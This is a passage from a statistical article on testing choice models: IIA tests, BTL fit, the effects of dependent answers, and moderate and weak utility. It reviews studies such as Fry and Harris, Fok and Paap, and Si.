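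An example in Hausman and McFadden's own paper supports Rouwendal. To calculate the test's exact size, they used a model of three options with a single feature, which equals 1 for the first option and 0 for the other two, so the model gives options 2 and 3 the same score. The test statistic is zero if equal numbers of people choose options 2 and 3, and grows as the numbers diverge. But a single Luce agent can prefer option 2 to option 3, so a rejection in this example shows that the two options need separate scores, not that IIA fails.

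### How often the tests are wrong

An older test by McFadden, Train and Tye compared how well the full-sample and restricted estimates predicted the restricted data. It rejected too rarely because the two estimates came from overlapping data, which made them too similar. Joel Horowitz used a separate half of the sample for each estimate, which made them differ too much.

In 1985, Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao proposed a compromise. Their test also splits the sample in half at random, but estimates the full model on each half and averages the coefficients, with a weight of 1/√2 (about 0.71) on the first half and 0.29 on the second. The analyst then removes the people in the second half who chose a particular option and re-estimates the coefficients from the rest of that half. The statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the re-estimated coefficients and the averaged ones.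 With these weights, the two sets of estimates overlap just enough for the statistic to follow a chi-squared distribution in large samples. However, a different random split can lead to a different conclusion.

Fry and Harris (1993), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, checked these tests on simulated choices among three options, with expected shares of 45%, 40% and 15%. IIA was true, so each test should have rejected in about 5% of the 1,000 samples. These are the rejection rates when they dropped the least popular option:

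| Test | 250 people | 500 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman-McFadden | 10.1% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| Small-Hsiao | 6.8% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Horowitz | 25.8% | 25.1% | 26.7% |
| McFadden-Train-Tye | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the Hausman-McFadden test also depended on which option was dropped. With 250 people, it was 3.0% without the first option and 10.1% without the third.

To compare power, Fry and Harris adjusted the critical values so that every test had a size of 5%. They then made the shocks to options 1 and 2 positively correlated, as they might be for two similar buses. With 1,000 people, the Hausman-McFadden test rejected IIA at most 12.5% of the time and the Small-Hsiao test at most 6.6%, hardly more than the 5% rate when IIA was true.

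They also simulated populations in which some people always chose the same option and the rest followed Luce's formula. When half the population always chose option 3, the Hausman-McFadden test rejected 94% of the time with 1,000 people. Dropping option 3 left only the people who followed the formula, so the estimates changed substantially. But when 30% always chose option 1, 15% option 2 and 5% option 3, none of the six tests in the study rejected even 10% of the time, although half the population still had fixed choices.

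Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, found that the size of common IIA tests depends on how the features in the data are structured. They concluded that tests based on dropping an option are "unsatisfactory for applied work". Nicholas (2006), summarizing their earlier results, reported that the Hausman-McFadden test had poor size on some kinds of data even with more than 1,000 observations, and that the Small-Hsiao test sometimes did even with more than 500.

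### Repairing the variance

The Hausman-McFadden statistic is meant to be a squared gap divided by a variance, but it is sometimes negative. Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, traces this to an improper variance matrix. In theory, the estimate from the restricted menu has the larger variance, but the analyst estimates both variances from the sample, and chance can reverse their order.

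Suppose the two estimates of a coefficient differ by 0.01, and the full-sample estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the restricted estimate's standard error is 0.048, the statistic is −0.5. If it is 0.0501, the denominator is tiny and the statistic is about 10, large enough to reject IIA even though the two estimates are nearly the same. Vijverberg warns that positive values of the statistic can therefore be misleading too. Vijverberg also finds that, with the correct variance, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution even in small samples.

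Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, test the model without having to choose which option to drop. If the model is true, then among people who chose either of two options, the choice between them follows a logistic curve with the same coefficients as in the full model. Four options form six pairs, although three well-chosen pairs are enough to estimate all the coefficients. Their better test uses the generalized method of moments (GMM) to check whether one set of coefficients fits all six pairs.

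They simulated 10,000 samples of choices among four options for each case below. The first pair of columns shows how often each test rejected the model when it was true, at a nominal level of 5%. The other columns show power, with critical values adjusted to give every test the same size. In the case with similar options, the four options formed two similar pairs. In the last case, each person followed Luce's formula, but people differed in how much they liked each option.

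| Test | Model true, 1,000 people | Model true, 10,000 | Similar options, 1,000 | Similar options, 10,000 | Different tastes, 1,000 | Different tastes, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman-McFadden | 15% | 8% | 25% | 81% | 7% | 49% |
| Small-Hsiao | 6% | 5% | 10% | 42% | 5% | 15% |
| GMM, all pairs | 5% | 5% | 80% | 97% | 16% | 66% |

The GMM test is clearly the best of the three in these simulations. Fok and Paap's other new test, which compares pairwise estimates with full-sample ones, rejected a true model up to 15% of the time. But with 10,000 people, the GMM test rejects two thirds of the time when people's tastes differ and everyone obeys the axiom, so a rejection isn't evidence that any individual violates IIA. The test also uses data from a single menu, so, like the older tests, it depends on the assumed effect of the features.

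### How many choices a general test needs

Seshadri and Ugander proved a limit on how well any test of IIA can perform. If a test must work against every possible violation on a fixed collection of menus, the number of choices it needs grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the sum of the sizes of the menus.

If the collection contains every menu of two or more from n options, d = n · 2<sup>n−1</sup> − n, so the requirement grows exponentially with n. √d is about 1,056 for the 17 snacks in Clithero's experiment and about 127,000 for 30 options. If the collection contains only pairs, d = n(n − 1), and √d is about 16 for 17 options and 29 for 30. The bound also includes a constant factor, so these figures show how fast the requirement grows but not the actual sample sizes.

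The proof uses violations that do not change the fitted scores, such as the Condorcet cycle in pairwise data. Larger menus allow many more such cycles, and the probabilities in each can shift in either direction.

A birthday problem roughly explains the square root. Each choice falls into one of d categories, defined by the menu and the option chosen. If it isn't known in advance which categories are more likely than they should be, a single choice in a category provides little evidence, so the test relies on categories with at least two choices. Such repeats start to become common when the number of choices reaches about √d, just as 23 people make a shared birthday more likely than not.

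The result is a lower bound, so a test this efficient may not exist. The bound still allows for tests that need fewer choices than the classical chi-squared approach, which needs a number proportional to d.

The bound also assumes that the analyst does not know which violation to look for. An analyst who suspects that two buses are close substitutes can compare the odds of car against red bus with and without the blue bus, and ignore every other menu. The 160 choices per menu calculated above are enough to detect a doubling of the odds, however many ways to travel the city has.

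Analysts can also test Luce's axiom with data from a single menu by using the nested logit model, which groups similar options and adds one parameter, λ. For a car and two grouped buses with equal scores, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2<sup>λ</sup>). This is Luce's one third when λ = 1, and it approaches one half as λ approaches zero. When Hausman and McFadden grouped the electric and gas dryers, they estimated λ at 0.36. The likelihood-ratio statistic for λ = 1 was 6.8, above the critical value of 3.84 for one degree of freedom.

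However, a test can miss the kind of violation it was designed to detect. One test in Fry and Harris's study was designed to detect people who always choose the same option. With 1,000 people, it rejected the axiom 75% of the time when about 9% of the population did so, while the Hausman-McFadden test rejected it at most 22% of the time. But when half the population always chose the same option, with these people divided among the three options in the same proportions as before, the specialized test rejected the axiom only 0.2% of the time.

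## What tests of fit miss when tastes differ

Pairwise tests of BTL can also fail to detect large groups of people with fixed choices. The six groups with fixed rankings described earlier, 105 people in all, produce pairwise shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, which BTL scores of 4, 2 and 1 match exactly. If every choice comes from a different person, a 5% test rejects BTL in about 5% of samples, whether the sample has a thousand choices or a billion. Two people picked at random from this population have the same ranking only about a quarter of the time.

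BTL can fit aggregate choices perfectly even when people disagree about every pair of options. Suppose half of a population ranks three options in the order 1, 2, 3 and the other half ranks them in reverse. Choices between any two options then split evenly, so BTL fits perfectly with three equal scores, although nobody is indifferent between any two options.

Real data can behave similarly. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses the choices of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six European universities in pairs as places to spend a semester abroad. If each tie counts as half a win for both universities, a Thurstone model with one score per university fits the 15 pooled shares with an average error of less than 1.5 percentage points. The published counts and scores give a chi-squared statistic of about 5.5 with ten degrees of freedom, far below the critical value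 of 18.3.

But the students clearly had different tastes. When Cattelan added their language skills to the model, a good knowledge of Italian raised Milan's score by 1.00, Spanish raised Barcelona's by 0.83 and French raised Paris's by 0.65. The effect of Italian is about as large as the entire gap in the pooled model between the most popular university (London) and the least popular (Stockholm), which is 0.98.

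### How many choices reveal a bad fit

When differences in taste push the pooled shares away from BTL, the sample needed to detect the departure varies greatly. With three options, the test has one degree of freedom, and its statistic behaves approximately like (Z + d)², where Z is standard normal. The shift d is zero if BTL is true and otherwise grows with the square root of the number of choices observed. Its square, d², is called the noncentrality and is roughly the value the statistic would take if the observed shares exactly equalled the true probabilities.

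The test rejects when Z + d is above 1.96 or below −1.96. To reject 80% of the time, d must be about 2.80, so the noncentrality, d², must be about 7.85. In the polarised population, Pearson's statistic was 9.31 with 50 choices per pair, or 0.186 for each choice per pair. Reaching 7.85 at that rate requires about 42 choices per pair.

The same calculation for the two groups that disagree only about option 2 gives about 640. The closest BTL model is off by 0.025 on each of their pooled shares, compared with 0.110 for the polarised population. Since the noncentrality depends on the square of the error, an error about four times smaller requires roughly fifteen times as many choices. (The ratio is not exactly the square, because shares near 0 or 1 vary less by chance.)

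| Population | Pooled p<sub>12</sub>, p<sub>23</sub>, p<sub>13</sub> | BTL's error on each share | Choices per pair for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised population | 0.900, 0.545, 0.633 | 0.110 | 42 |
| 60% rank 1, 2, 3 and 40% rank 3, 2, 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.033 | 600 |
| Two groups that disagree about option 2 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.025 | 640 |
| The same two groups, with scores of 1.5 in place of 9 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.6 | 0.0003 | 5.7 million |
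| Half rank 1, 2, 3 and half rank 3, 2, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |
| Six groups with fixed rankings | 0.667, 0.667, 0.8 | 0 | No number is enough |

The table shows that a test's power doesn't reliably indicate how much people disagree. Everyone in the polarised population tends to prefer option 1 to option 2, yet 42 choices per pair are enough to reject BTL. When two camps of 60% and 40% disagree about every pair, rejecting BTL takes about 600 choices per pair, and when the camps are equal in size, no amount of data is enough.

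How much we learn when the test doesn't reject BTL therefore depends on the population. With 50 choices per pair, the test would reject BTL 86% of the time for the polarised population but only 12% of the time for the two groups that disagree about option 2, so we would learn almost nothing from a failure to reject in the second case.

Mosteller (1951) introduced the first such test in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* and calculated its power. Suppose there are three options with nearly even splits, and one choice probability is 12.5 percentage points away from the value that the other two imply. With 48 choices per pair, this difference is only one standard error, and the rejection rate is 16% according to Mosteller's table. Reaching 80% power would take about 380 choices per pair.

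### When people repeat their answers

These calculations assume that all the choices are independent. Suppose instead that BTL fits the pooled shares exactly, different people answer each pair, and each person answers the same question ten times, always the same way. Each person's nine later answers then add no information, as in the earlier coin example.

Kish (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, gives the standard formula for this problem. The variance of a sum of K answers from one person includes K variances and K(K − 1) covariances. If every two answers have a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

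1 + (K − 1)ρ,

known as the design effect. Here K = 10 and ρ = 1, so the design effect is 10 and the chi-squared statistic is ten times as large as it should be. The test rejects whenever 10Z² exceeds 3.84, which means whenever Z is more than 0.62 away from zero. This happens about 54% of the time instead of 5%. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because the statistic remains ten times too large.

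Repeated answers from the same person can distort the test even if they aren't identical. If half the people pick the first option with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, as in an earlier example, differences between people account for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.24. The correlation between two answers from the same person is then 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. With ten answers per person and the same correlation on all three pairs, the design effect is about 4.4 and the test rejects 35% of the time.

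The error also grows with the number of options. Suppose each person answers one question twice, with a correlation of 0.2 between the two answers, so that the design effect is 1.2. With three options, the test rejects about 7% of the time, which most analysts could accept. With 17 options, there are 120 degrees of freedom, and the test rejects about 43% of the time with the same design effect. A chi-squared variable with many degrees of freedom varies little relative to its average, so even a 20% increase takes it past the critical value in many samples.

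### When the same people answer every pair

In many experiments, each person answers every pair once, as Thurstone's students and the subjects in Clithero's snack experiment did. The resulting dependence among each person's answers can make the test reject too rarely.

Suppose all three pairs split evenly, and consider how many of the statements "1 beats 2", "2 beats 3" and "3 beats 1" are true of one person's choices. If the choices are independent, the number ranges from 0 to 3, with a variance of 3/4. But if the person has a fixed ranking, the number is always 1 or 2, so the variance is only 1/4. The test measures the imbalance between the two directions of the cycle, and people with fixed rankings never choose in a cycle. Their answers therefore produce less chance variation than the test allows for.

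The six groups with fixed rankings give an exact example. The test checks whether the log-odds of 1 over 2 plus the log-odds of 2 over 3 minus the log-odds of 1 over 3 equals zero. In a large sample, one person's choice on a pair moves the estimated log-odds in proportion to 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is the probability of choosing the first option. This is 4.5 when p is 2/3 and 6.25 when p is 4/5. Each person therefore contributes to the sum 4.5 if they choose 1 over 2, plus 4.5 if they choose 2 over 3, minus 6.25 if they choose 1 over 3, minus 1 to make the average zero.

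| Ranking, best to worst | People out of 105 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 40 | 1.75 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 20 | −2.75 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 24 | −2.75 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 5 | −1 |

The average of the squared contributions is 6.25. If different people had answered each pair, the variances of the three terms would add up to 4.5 + 4.5 + 6.25 = 15.25, which is the figure the test uses. The true standard deviation is therefore √(6.25/15.25), or 64%, of the value the test uses. The test rejects only when Z is more than 1.96/0.64 = 3.06 true standard deviations from zero, which happens about 0.2% of the time instead of 5%.

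A test that rarely rejects a true model is also less able to detect a false one. A test with the correct variance needs about half as many people to reach 80% power against small departures from these shares.

No fixed correction will work, because the pooled shares don't determine the variance. The group of 15 people described earlier, a fifth of whom hold the reverse of the most common ranking, has the same three shares, but the variance of its contributions is 3.85 and the test rejects only about 0.01% of the time.

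Bock (1958), in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons*, pointed out that individual differences in preference make the errors in the observed shares correlated. Mosteller's 1951 test ignores this correlation, and Bock concluded that it therefore tends to accept the model when it is false. Bock also derived bounds on the effect, which allow a valid test in some cases.

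Mosteller had noticed something similar in baseball. The 1948 results for eight American League teams gave a chi-squared statistic of 14.78 with 21 degrees of freedom, and results from other seasons usually fitted too well. One explanation was that teams play each opponent both at home and away. If a team wins 25% of its away games and 75% of its home games against an opponent, and plays equal numbers of each, the variance of its total wins is 25% lower than if it had an even chance in every game.

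The same thing may have happened with the Vienna students. Independent choices would give a chi-squared statistic of 10 on average, and theirs was about 5.5. Because every student was asked about every pair, and ties counted as half a win, the statistic should be lower than usual. But independent choices would also give a value that low about 14% of the time.

The same data can have both repeated answers and shared respondents. If the 105 people each answered all three pairs ten times and never changed their minds, the variance would be about four times what the test assumes, and the test would reject about a third of the time.

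### Tests that allow for dependence

The simplest remedy is to treat the person, not the choice, as the unit of data. An analyst can resample by person as follows:

1. Draw people at random from the sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. Keep all of each person's answers together, and recalculate the sum of the log-odds.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and use the standard deviation of the results in place of the usual standard error.

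For the six groups, this would give the correct variance of 6.25 without assuming anything about why people's answers are related. If different people answer each pair, the analyst resamples separately within each group. The method needs a reasonably large number of people, however many choices each one makes.

Adding up each person's contributions, as in the table above, gives the same variance without resampling. Another option is to correct the chi-squared statistic. The documentation for SAS, a statistical software package, describes the Rao-Scott method for two-way tables, which adjusts Pearson's statistic using the estimated design effects. With several degrees of freedom, the design effect can differ from one direction to another, so dividing the statistic by a single number is an approximation.

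All these methods require a record of who made each choice, and some public releases of Chatbot Arena votes leave that record out. Simulating the critical value doesn't solve the problem if the simulated choices are independent and the real ones are not.

Resampling also needs more care when the hypothesis is an inequality. Si's test for mixtures of people measures the distance from the pooled shares to a solid with flat faces. The chance variation in this distance changes abruptly at an edge or a corner of the solid, so the standard bootstrap can have the wrong error rate. Si uses a modified bootstrap, the numerical delta method, which keeps the error rate correct in large samples wherever the true probabilities lie and allows for different ways of assigning people to pairs.

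A more ambitious approach is to model the dependence. Agresti (1992) notes that analysts can allow for it in Bradley-Terry models when the same raters compare every pair. Cattelan reviews several such models that address different parts of the problem. In one by Lancaster and Quade, a person's choice probability on each pair varies around the BTL value. This correlates a person's repeated answers to the same question but leaves answers to different questions independent, so the model can't correct the 0.2% error.

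Other models give each person their own scores. In Böckenholt's model, person s has the score μ<sub>i</sub> + U<sub>si</sub> for option i, where μ<sub>i</sub> is the population average and U<sub>si</sub> is that person's departure from it. Someone who particularly likes option 1 tends to choose it over every other option, so their answers to different pairs are correlated.

These models are hard to fit because the probability of one person's full set of answers is an integral over many dimensions. One formulation has a dimension for every pair of items, so six universities require 15. Cattelan recommends pairwise likelihood, which multiplies the joint probabilities of every two answers from the same person and so requires only two-dimensional integrals. The standard errors come from summing each person's contributions.

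In simulations with 100 people and four options, pairwise likelihood estimated the average scores well. In the more flexible of two models, its estimates of how people's scores varied were less reliable, and their nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 91% to 94% of the time. The standard likelihood-ratio test is also invalid with pairwise likelihood, because twice the difference in log pairwise likelihood doesn't follow the usual chi-squared distribution.

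Different patterns of tastes can fit the same data perfectly, because choices depend only on differences between scores. Cattelan gives a three-option example in which independent scores with equal variances produce the same choice probabilities as positively correlated scores with unequal variances.

### Whether individuals are consistent

The example of diners who switch between chicken and steak when frogs' legs join the menu showed that pooled choices can fit random utility even if every individual is inconsistent. A perfect fit to BTL on pairs doesn't show that individuals are consistent either. The pairwise shares of 2/3 for 1 over 2, 2/3 for 2 over 3 and 4/5 for 1 over 3 could also come from 105 people of whom only 49 rank the options, all in the order 1, 2, 3. Another 21 always choose 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, and the remaining 35 always choose the reverse. BTL fits the pooled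 shares exactly, even though more than half of these people choose in a cycle.

For data that also include larger menus, *Irrational Random Utility Models* gives the exact condition under which everyone could be irrational, meaning that no fixed ranking explains any person's choices. With three options, anyone who picks option 1 from the full menu and from both pairs that contain it is consistent, whatever they choose between the other two. An irrational person can therefore pick option 1 from at most two of those three menus. If everyone is irrational, option 1's shares on the three menus add up to at most 2, and the same is true of the other options.

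The paper proves that these limits are also sufficient. With more options, there is one condition for each ranking. The analyst takes every menu except the pair of lowest-ranked options and adds up the shares of people who choose the option the ranking puts first. If there are K menus, the total must be at most K − 2. If it is higher, so many people's choices agree with the ranking that some people must follow it on every menu.

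In the population of 105, option 1's shares are 4/7 on the full menu, 2/3 against option 2 and 4/5 against option 3. They add up to 214/105, which is 4/105 above the limit of 2. At least four of the 105 people must therefore have a consistent ranking, but the other 101 could all be irrational and the pooled choices would still follow Luce's formula on every menu.

With slightly closer scores, everyone could be irrational. Under Luce's formula, this is possible whenever no option's score is more than K − 2 times another's, where K is the number of menus in the data. If the data cover every menu of two or more options, that limit is 2 for three options and 24 for five. Under random utility in general, everyone could be irrational whenever no ranking describes more than a quarter of the population.

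The result is less alarming than it may sound, because each irrational person in the proof follows a ranking on all but one menu. Their departures from rankings also have to balance. In the example with chicken and steak, the two kinds of irrational diner must be equally common, so if 51% of diners choose chicken and 49% choose steak on both menus, at least 2% must be consistent.

A rejection of random utility is equally weak evidence of how many people are irrational. Suppose 98% of diners choose chicken over steak, 99% choose chicken when frogs' legs are also available, and everyone rejects frogs' legs when they are paired with either dish. Chicken's share rises when the menu grows, which random utility forbids. But at most 3% of diners ever pass up chicken (2% on the first menu plus 1% on the second), so at least 97% have a consistent ranking. The pooled choices violate random utility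 because of those few diners, whereas the population of 105 could fit it with only four consistent people.

### When the group fits better than its members

Grocery purchases give a real example of a group that fits a model none of its members fit. In *Assessing Misspecification and Aggregation for Structured Preferences*, Allen and Rehbeck (2019) studied 494 American households' purchases of 375 food goods over 26 four-week periods between 1991 and 1993. They tested quasilinear utility, in which a shopper maximizes the dollar value of the goods plus the money left over. Under this model, a rise in income alone never changes what the shopper buys.

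For each household, they calculated the smallest number of dollars ε for which some quasilinear utility function puts every period's purchases within ε of the best possible choice. An ε of zero means the household fits exactly, but the smallest ε for any household was $5.73. The average was $31.96 per period, compared with average spending of $213.75.

The average purchases of all 494 households, however, fitted the model exactly. To allow for chance in which households were sampled, Allen and Rehbeck resampled whole households, keeping each household's 26 periods together. The 95% confidence interval for the representative agent's ε ran from 0 to $3.17, entirely below the smallest ε of any household.

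Part of the explanation is that the ε of the average purchases can't exceed the average of the individual ε's, as Allen and Rehbeck prove. Suppose one shopper buys 2 units at a price of $1 and 6 units at $2, while another buys 6 units at $1 and 2 at $2. The first shopper buys more when the price rises, which is inconsistent with the model, and has an ε of $2. But their average is 4 units at both prices, which is consistent with it. BTL has no such guarantee, as the polarised population showed.

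The theorem doesn't guarantee that the average will fit exactly, and Allen and Rehbeck give evidence that their result is not automatic. If households bought random amounts regardless of price, their average purchases would have only a 1 in 26 factorial chance of fitting the model, however many households there were. In simulations that drew smaller groups from the data, the average ε fell to about $7 for 10 households and $3 for 25. But even samples of 494 households, drawn with replacement, fitted exactly only 63% of the time.

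The household test allows no randomness, so a household would fail it whether its tastes changed from month to month or it made mistakes. Allen and Rehbeck don't try to separate these explanations. The title of a later version, *Satisficing, Aggregation, and Quasilinear Utility* (Allen and Rehbeck 2020), reflects a third explanation, that households settle for purchases that are good enough. The explanation matters for welfare because if the misses are mistakes, better choices would have made households better off by up to the amount of the miss, but if tastes changed, households may have lost nothing.

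Allen and Rehbeck contrast their result with a 2016 study of Spanish households by Cherchye and colleagues, which found the reverse pattern. Individual households fitted a model of consistent choice, but no representative consumer fitted them all together. The two studies used different models and types of goods, so it's unclear which difference explains the opposite results. Together they show that an analyst can't infer how well individuals fit from how well the group does, or the other way round.

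### What each result supports

The table below assumes that the test allows for dependence between answers and that the people facing different pairs or menus have the same mix of tastes. If the test ignores dependence, repeated answers alone may cause a rejection, and shared respondents alone may produce a good fit.

| Result of the test | What the analyst can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
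| BTL not rejected | The data show no clear departure from BTL in the pooled choices. The sample size determines how large a departure the test could have missed. | Whether people agree, and whether any of them follows BTL |
| BTL rejected | Neither a single BTL agent nor a group of BTL choosers with identical scores explains the pooled choices. | Whether each person follows BTL with their own scores |
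| Every one-score model rejected | No single chooser with one score per option explains the pooled choices, whatever the curve. | Whether tastes differ, some pairs are harder to compare, or both |
| Random utility not rejected | Some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the choices. | Whether most people have a consistent ranking |
| Random utility rejected | No mixture of consistent rankings explains the pooled choices. | How many people are inconsistent, which may be very few |

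## Mixed tastes or hard comparisons

When pooled choices violate every one-score model, people may have different tastes, or some pairs may be harder to compare than others. The second explanation can apply even to a single person. He and Natenzon retell an example usually credited to Leonard Savage, in which a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child immediately picks it over the first bicycle but still hesitates between it and the pony.

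A one-score model cannot fit this child's choices. If the child chooses the first bicycle and the pony equally often, the two have the same score, so the child should choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony as often as over the first bicycle. The bicycles differ only in the bell, so they are easier to compare with each other than with a pony, which differs from them in almost every respect.

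### Moderate and weak utility

In 1976 Henry Halff proposed a model that gives each option a score and each pair of options its own difficulty, c(x,y):

p(x,y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / c(x,y)).

As in a Fechnerian model, F is an increasing curve with F(−d) = 1 − F(d). For a given score difference, greater difficulty brings the choice probabilities closer to 50:50. If every pair is equally difficult, the model is Fechnerian.

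Researchers call Halff's model moderate utility. Its difficulties behave like distances, so they satisfy c(x,z) ≤ c(x,y) + c(y,z). If x is easy to compare with y, and y with z, then x can't be extremely hard to compare with z. Weak utility uses the same formula without this restriction. (The restriction is also called a triangle inequality, but it applies to difficulties, not to choice probabilities as in random utility.)

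The strength of preference is the score difference divided by the difficulty. If the strengths for 1 over 2 and for 2 over 3 are both at least t, where t ≥ 0, then the score differences are at least t · c<sub>12</sub> and t · c<sub>23</sub>, and the difference between 1 and 3 is at least t(c<sub>12</sub> + c<sub>23</sub>). Under the restriction, this is at least t · c<sub>13</sub>, so the strength for 1 over 3 is also at least t. Therefore p<sub>13</sub> can't be below the smaller of p<sub>12</sub> and p<sub>23</sub>.

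This is moderate stochastic transitivity, except that p<sub>13</sub> must be strictly above the smaller of the two unless all three probabilities are equal. He and Natenzon proved that the condition is also sufficient. Their proof uses whole numbers as scores and makes each difficulty almost proportional to the score difference, with small adjustments that put the choice probabilities in the right order. They also proved that weak utility is equivalent to weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that majorities rank the options consistently.

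If p<sub>12</sub> is 0.6 and p<sub>23</sub> is 0.8, a one-score model requires p<sub>13</sub> to be above 0.8, moderate utility requires it to be above 0.6, and weak utility above 0.5. The gap between moderate and weak utility widens as the number of options grows. He and Natenzon counted the possible orders of the choice probabilities, from largest to smallest, for a given ranking of the options. Weak transitivity allows all of them, while moderate transitivity allows two thirds for three options, less than a quarter for four and less than one in 17 for five.

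Several familiar models are special cases of moderate utility. In Thurstone's complete law, the difficulty of comparing two options is the square root that Case V treats as constant. In the nested logit model, it is λ for two options in the same group and 1 for any other pair. Hausman and McFadden estimated λ at 0.36 for the two clothes dryers, so in this model comparing them is about a third as hard as comparing either one with having no dryer.

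But c can also measure how much people disagree, rather than how hard they find a comparison. Suppose everyone always picks their favourite, and people's scores follow normal distributions around the population average. The pooled share is then Φ applied to the ratio of the average score difference to its standard deviation across people. This standard deviation plays the role of c. It behaves like a distance as long as it isn't zero for any pair, so the population fits moderate utility even though nobody finds any comparison hard.

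Analysts can therefore mistake disagreement between people for difficulty in comparing options. He and Natenzon show that if p<sub>12</sub> > p<sub>13</sub> > p<sub>23</sub> ≥ 1/2, every moderate utility model that fits the data has c<sub>13</sub> > c<sub>12</sub>. In the polarised population, these probabilities are 0.900, 0.633 and 0.545, so a single agent would have to find 1 and 3 harder to compare than 1 and 2. But everyone in that population follows BTL, in which all pairs are equally hard to compare.

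With a fixed list of options, many combinations of scores, difficulties and curves fit the same choices. In a companion paper, He and Natenzon (2024) describe each option by measurable attributes instead. Under further conditions, choices then determine how much the options differ in value and in kind.

### Averaging people who obey a model

Si asks whether pooled choice shares could be a weighted average of the choice probabilities of individuals who each obey a given model, and calls this property collective rationalizability. The analyst finds all the sets of choice probabilities that one person could have under the model. The pooled shares that a population could produce are all the weighted averages of these, which form a convex set.

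Si proves that we only need to consider people whose choice probabilities are all 0, 1/2 or 1. Among one-score choosers who rank the options 1, 2, 3, there are five such types. One is certain about every pair, and another tosses a coin for all of them. The other three are certain that 1 beats 3 but toss a coin between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, or for both of those pairs. Weak utility adds three more types, including a person who always picks 1 over 2 and 2 over 3 but tosses a coin between 1 and 3. A computer can then search for weights on these types that reproduce the pooled shares, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how many groups the population contains.

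For three options, the result is a pair of limits on p<sub>12</sub> + p<sub>23</sub> + p<sub>31</sub>. Take someone with the ranking 1, 2, 3. Since p<sub>31</sub> = 1 − p<sub>13</sub>, the sum is

p<sub>12</sub> + p<sub>23</sub> + 1 − p<sub>13</sub>.

It is at least 1, because p<sub>12</sub> and p<sub>23</sub> are both at least 1/2. In a one-score model, p<sub>13</sub> is at least as large as p<sub>12</sub>, so the sum is at most 1 + p<sub>23</sub>, which can't exceed 2. Under weak utility, 1 − p<sub>13</sub> can be as large as 1/2 while p<sub>12</sub> and p<sub>23</sub> are both 1, so the sum can reach 5/2. Reversing someone's ranking changes the sum to 3 minus its old value, which gives a lower limit of 1/2 for weak utility and leaves the one-score limits unchanged. Averaging people can't take the sum outside these limits:

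- Mixed one-score choosers: 1 ≤ p<sub>12</sub> + p<sub>23</sub> + p<sub>31</sub> ≤ 2.
- Mixed weak-utility choosers: 1/2 ≤ p<sub>12</sub> + p<sub>23</sub> + p<sub>31</sub> ≤ 5/2.

Si shows that these limits are also sufficient. The limits for one-score choosers are the same as those for random utility. They also apply to moderate utility, because p<sub>13</sub> is at least as large as the smaller of p<sub>12</sub> and p<sub>23</sub>, and the larger is at most 1.

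The limits show when tastes, difficulty or both are needed. The first three rows below are examples from Si.

| p<sub>12</sub>, p<sub>23</sub>, p<sub>13</sub> | p<sub>12</sub> + p<sub>23</sub> + p<sub>31</sub> | One weak-utility agent | Mixed one-score choosers | Mixed weak-utility choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 2.2 | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 2 | Fails | Fits | Fits |
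| 0.65, 0.65, 0.1 | 2.2 | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 0.84, 0.58, 0.61 (KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks) | 1.81 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 2.7 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The first row repeats the earlier example. No mixture of fixed rankings can produce its shares, and letting each person's choices vary as in a one-score model doesn't help. One person who finds 1 and 3 very hard to compare could produce them. With a logistic curve and evenly spaced scores, c<sub>13</sub> would have to be about five times the sum of c<sub>12</sub> and c<sub>23</sub>, so weak utility can explain the choices but moderate utility can't.

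The second row is the Condorcet cycle. Its majorities don't rank the options consistently, so differences in how hard the comparisons are can't explain it unless tastes also differ.

The third row needs both explanations. Si reproduces it with equal numbers of two types of people. The first type has probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 and ranks the options 3, 1, 2. The second has probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1 and ranks them 2, 3, 1. Both types follow the pattern in the first row, choosing the better of two neighbouring options in their ranking with probability 0.9 but the best option over the worst with probability only 0.6.

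Pooled shares can sometimes even identify the hardest pair. If everyone finds 1 and 2 the hardest to compare, Si shows that the limits become

1 ≤ 2p<sub>12</sub> + p<sub>23</sub> + p<sub>31</sub> ≤ 3.

Choices on the hardest pair are closer to 50:50, so the sum counts them double. In the first row of the table, the sum is 3.1 if the hardest pair is either 1 and 2 or 2 and 3, which is outside the limits. Counting p<sub>31</sub> double gives 2.6, which is within them, so only 1 and 3 can be the hardest pair, whatever people's tastes are. For the snacks in the fourth row, all three sums are within the limits, so any pair could be the hardest.

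### Testing a mixture

By chance, observed shares can fall outside a set that contains the true probabilities. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2018) develops a test of whether a population of rational consumers could have produced a set of purchases, without assuming a particular form for their tastes. Si's test applies the same idea to populations of one-score, moderate-utility or weak-utility choosers.

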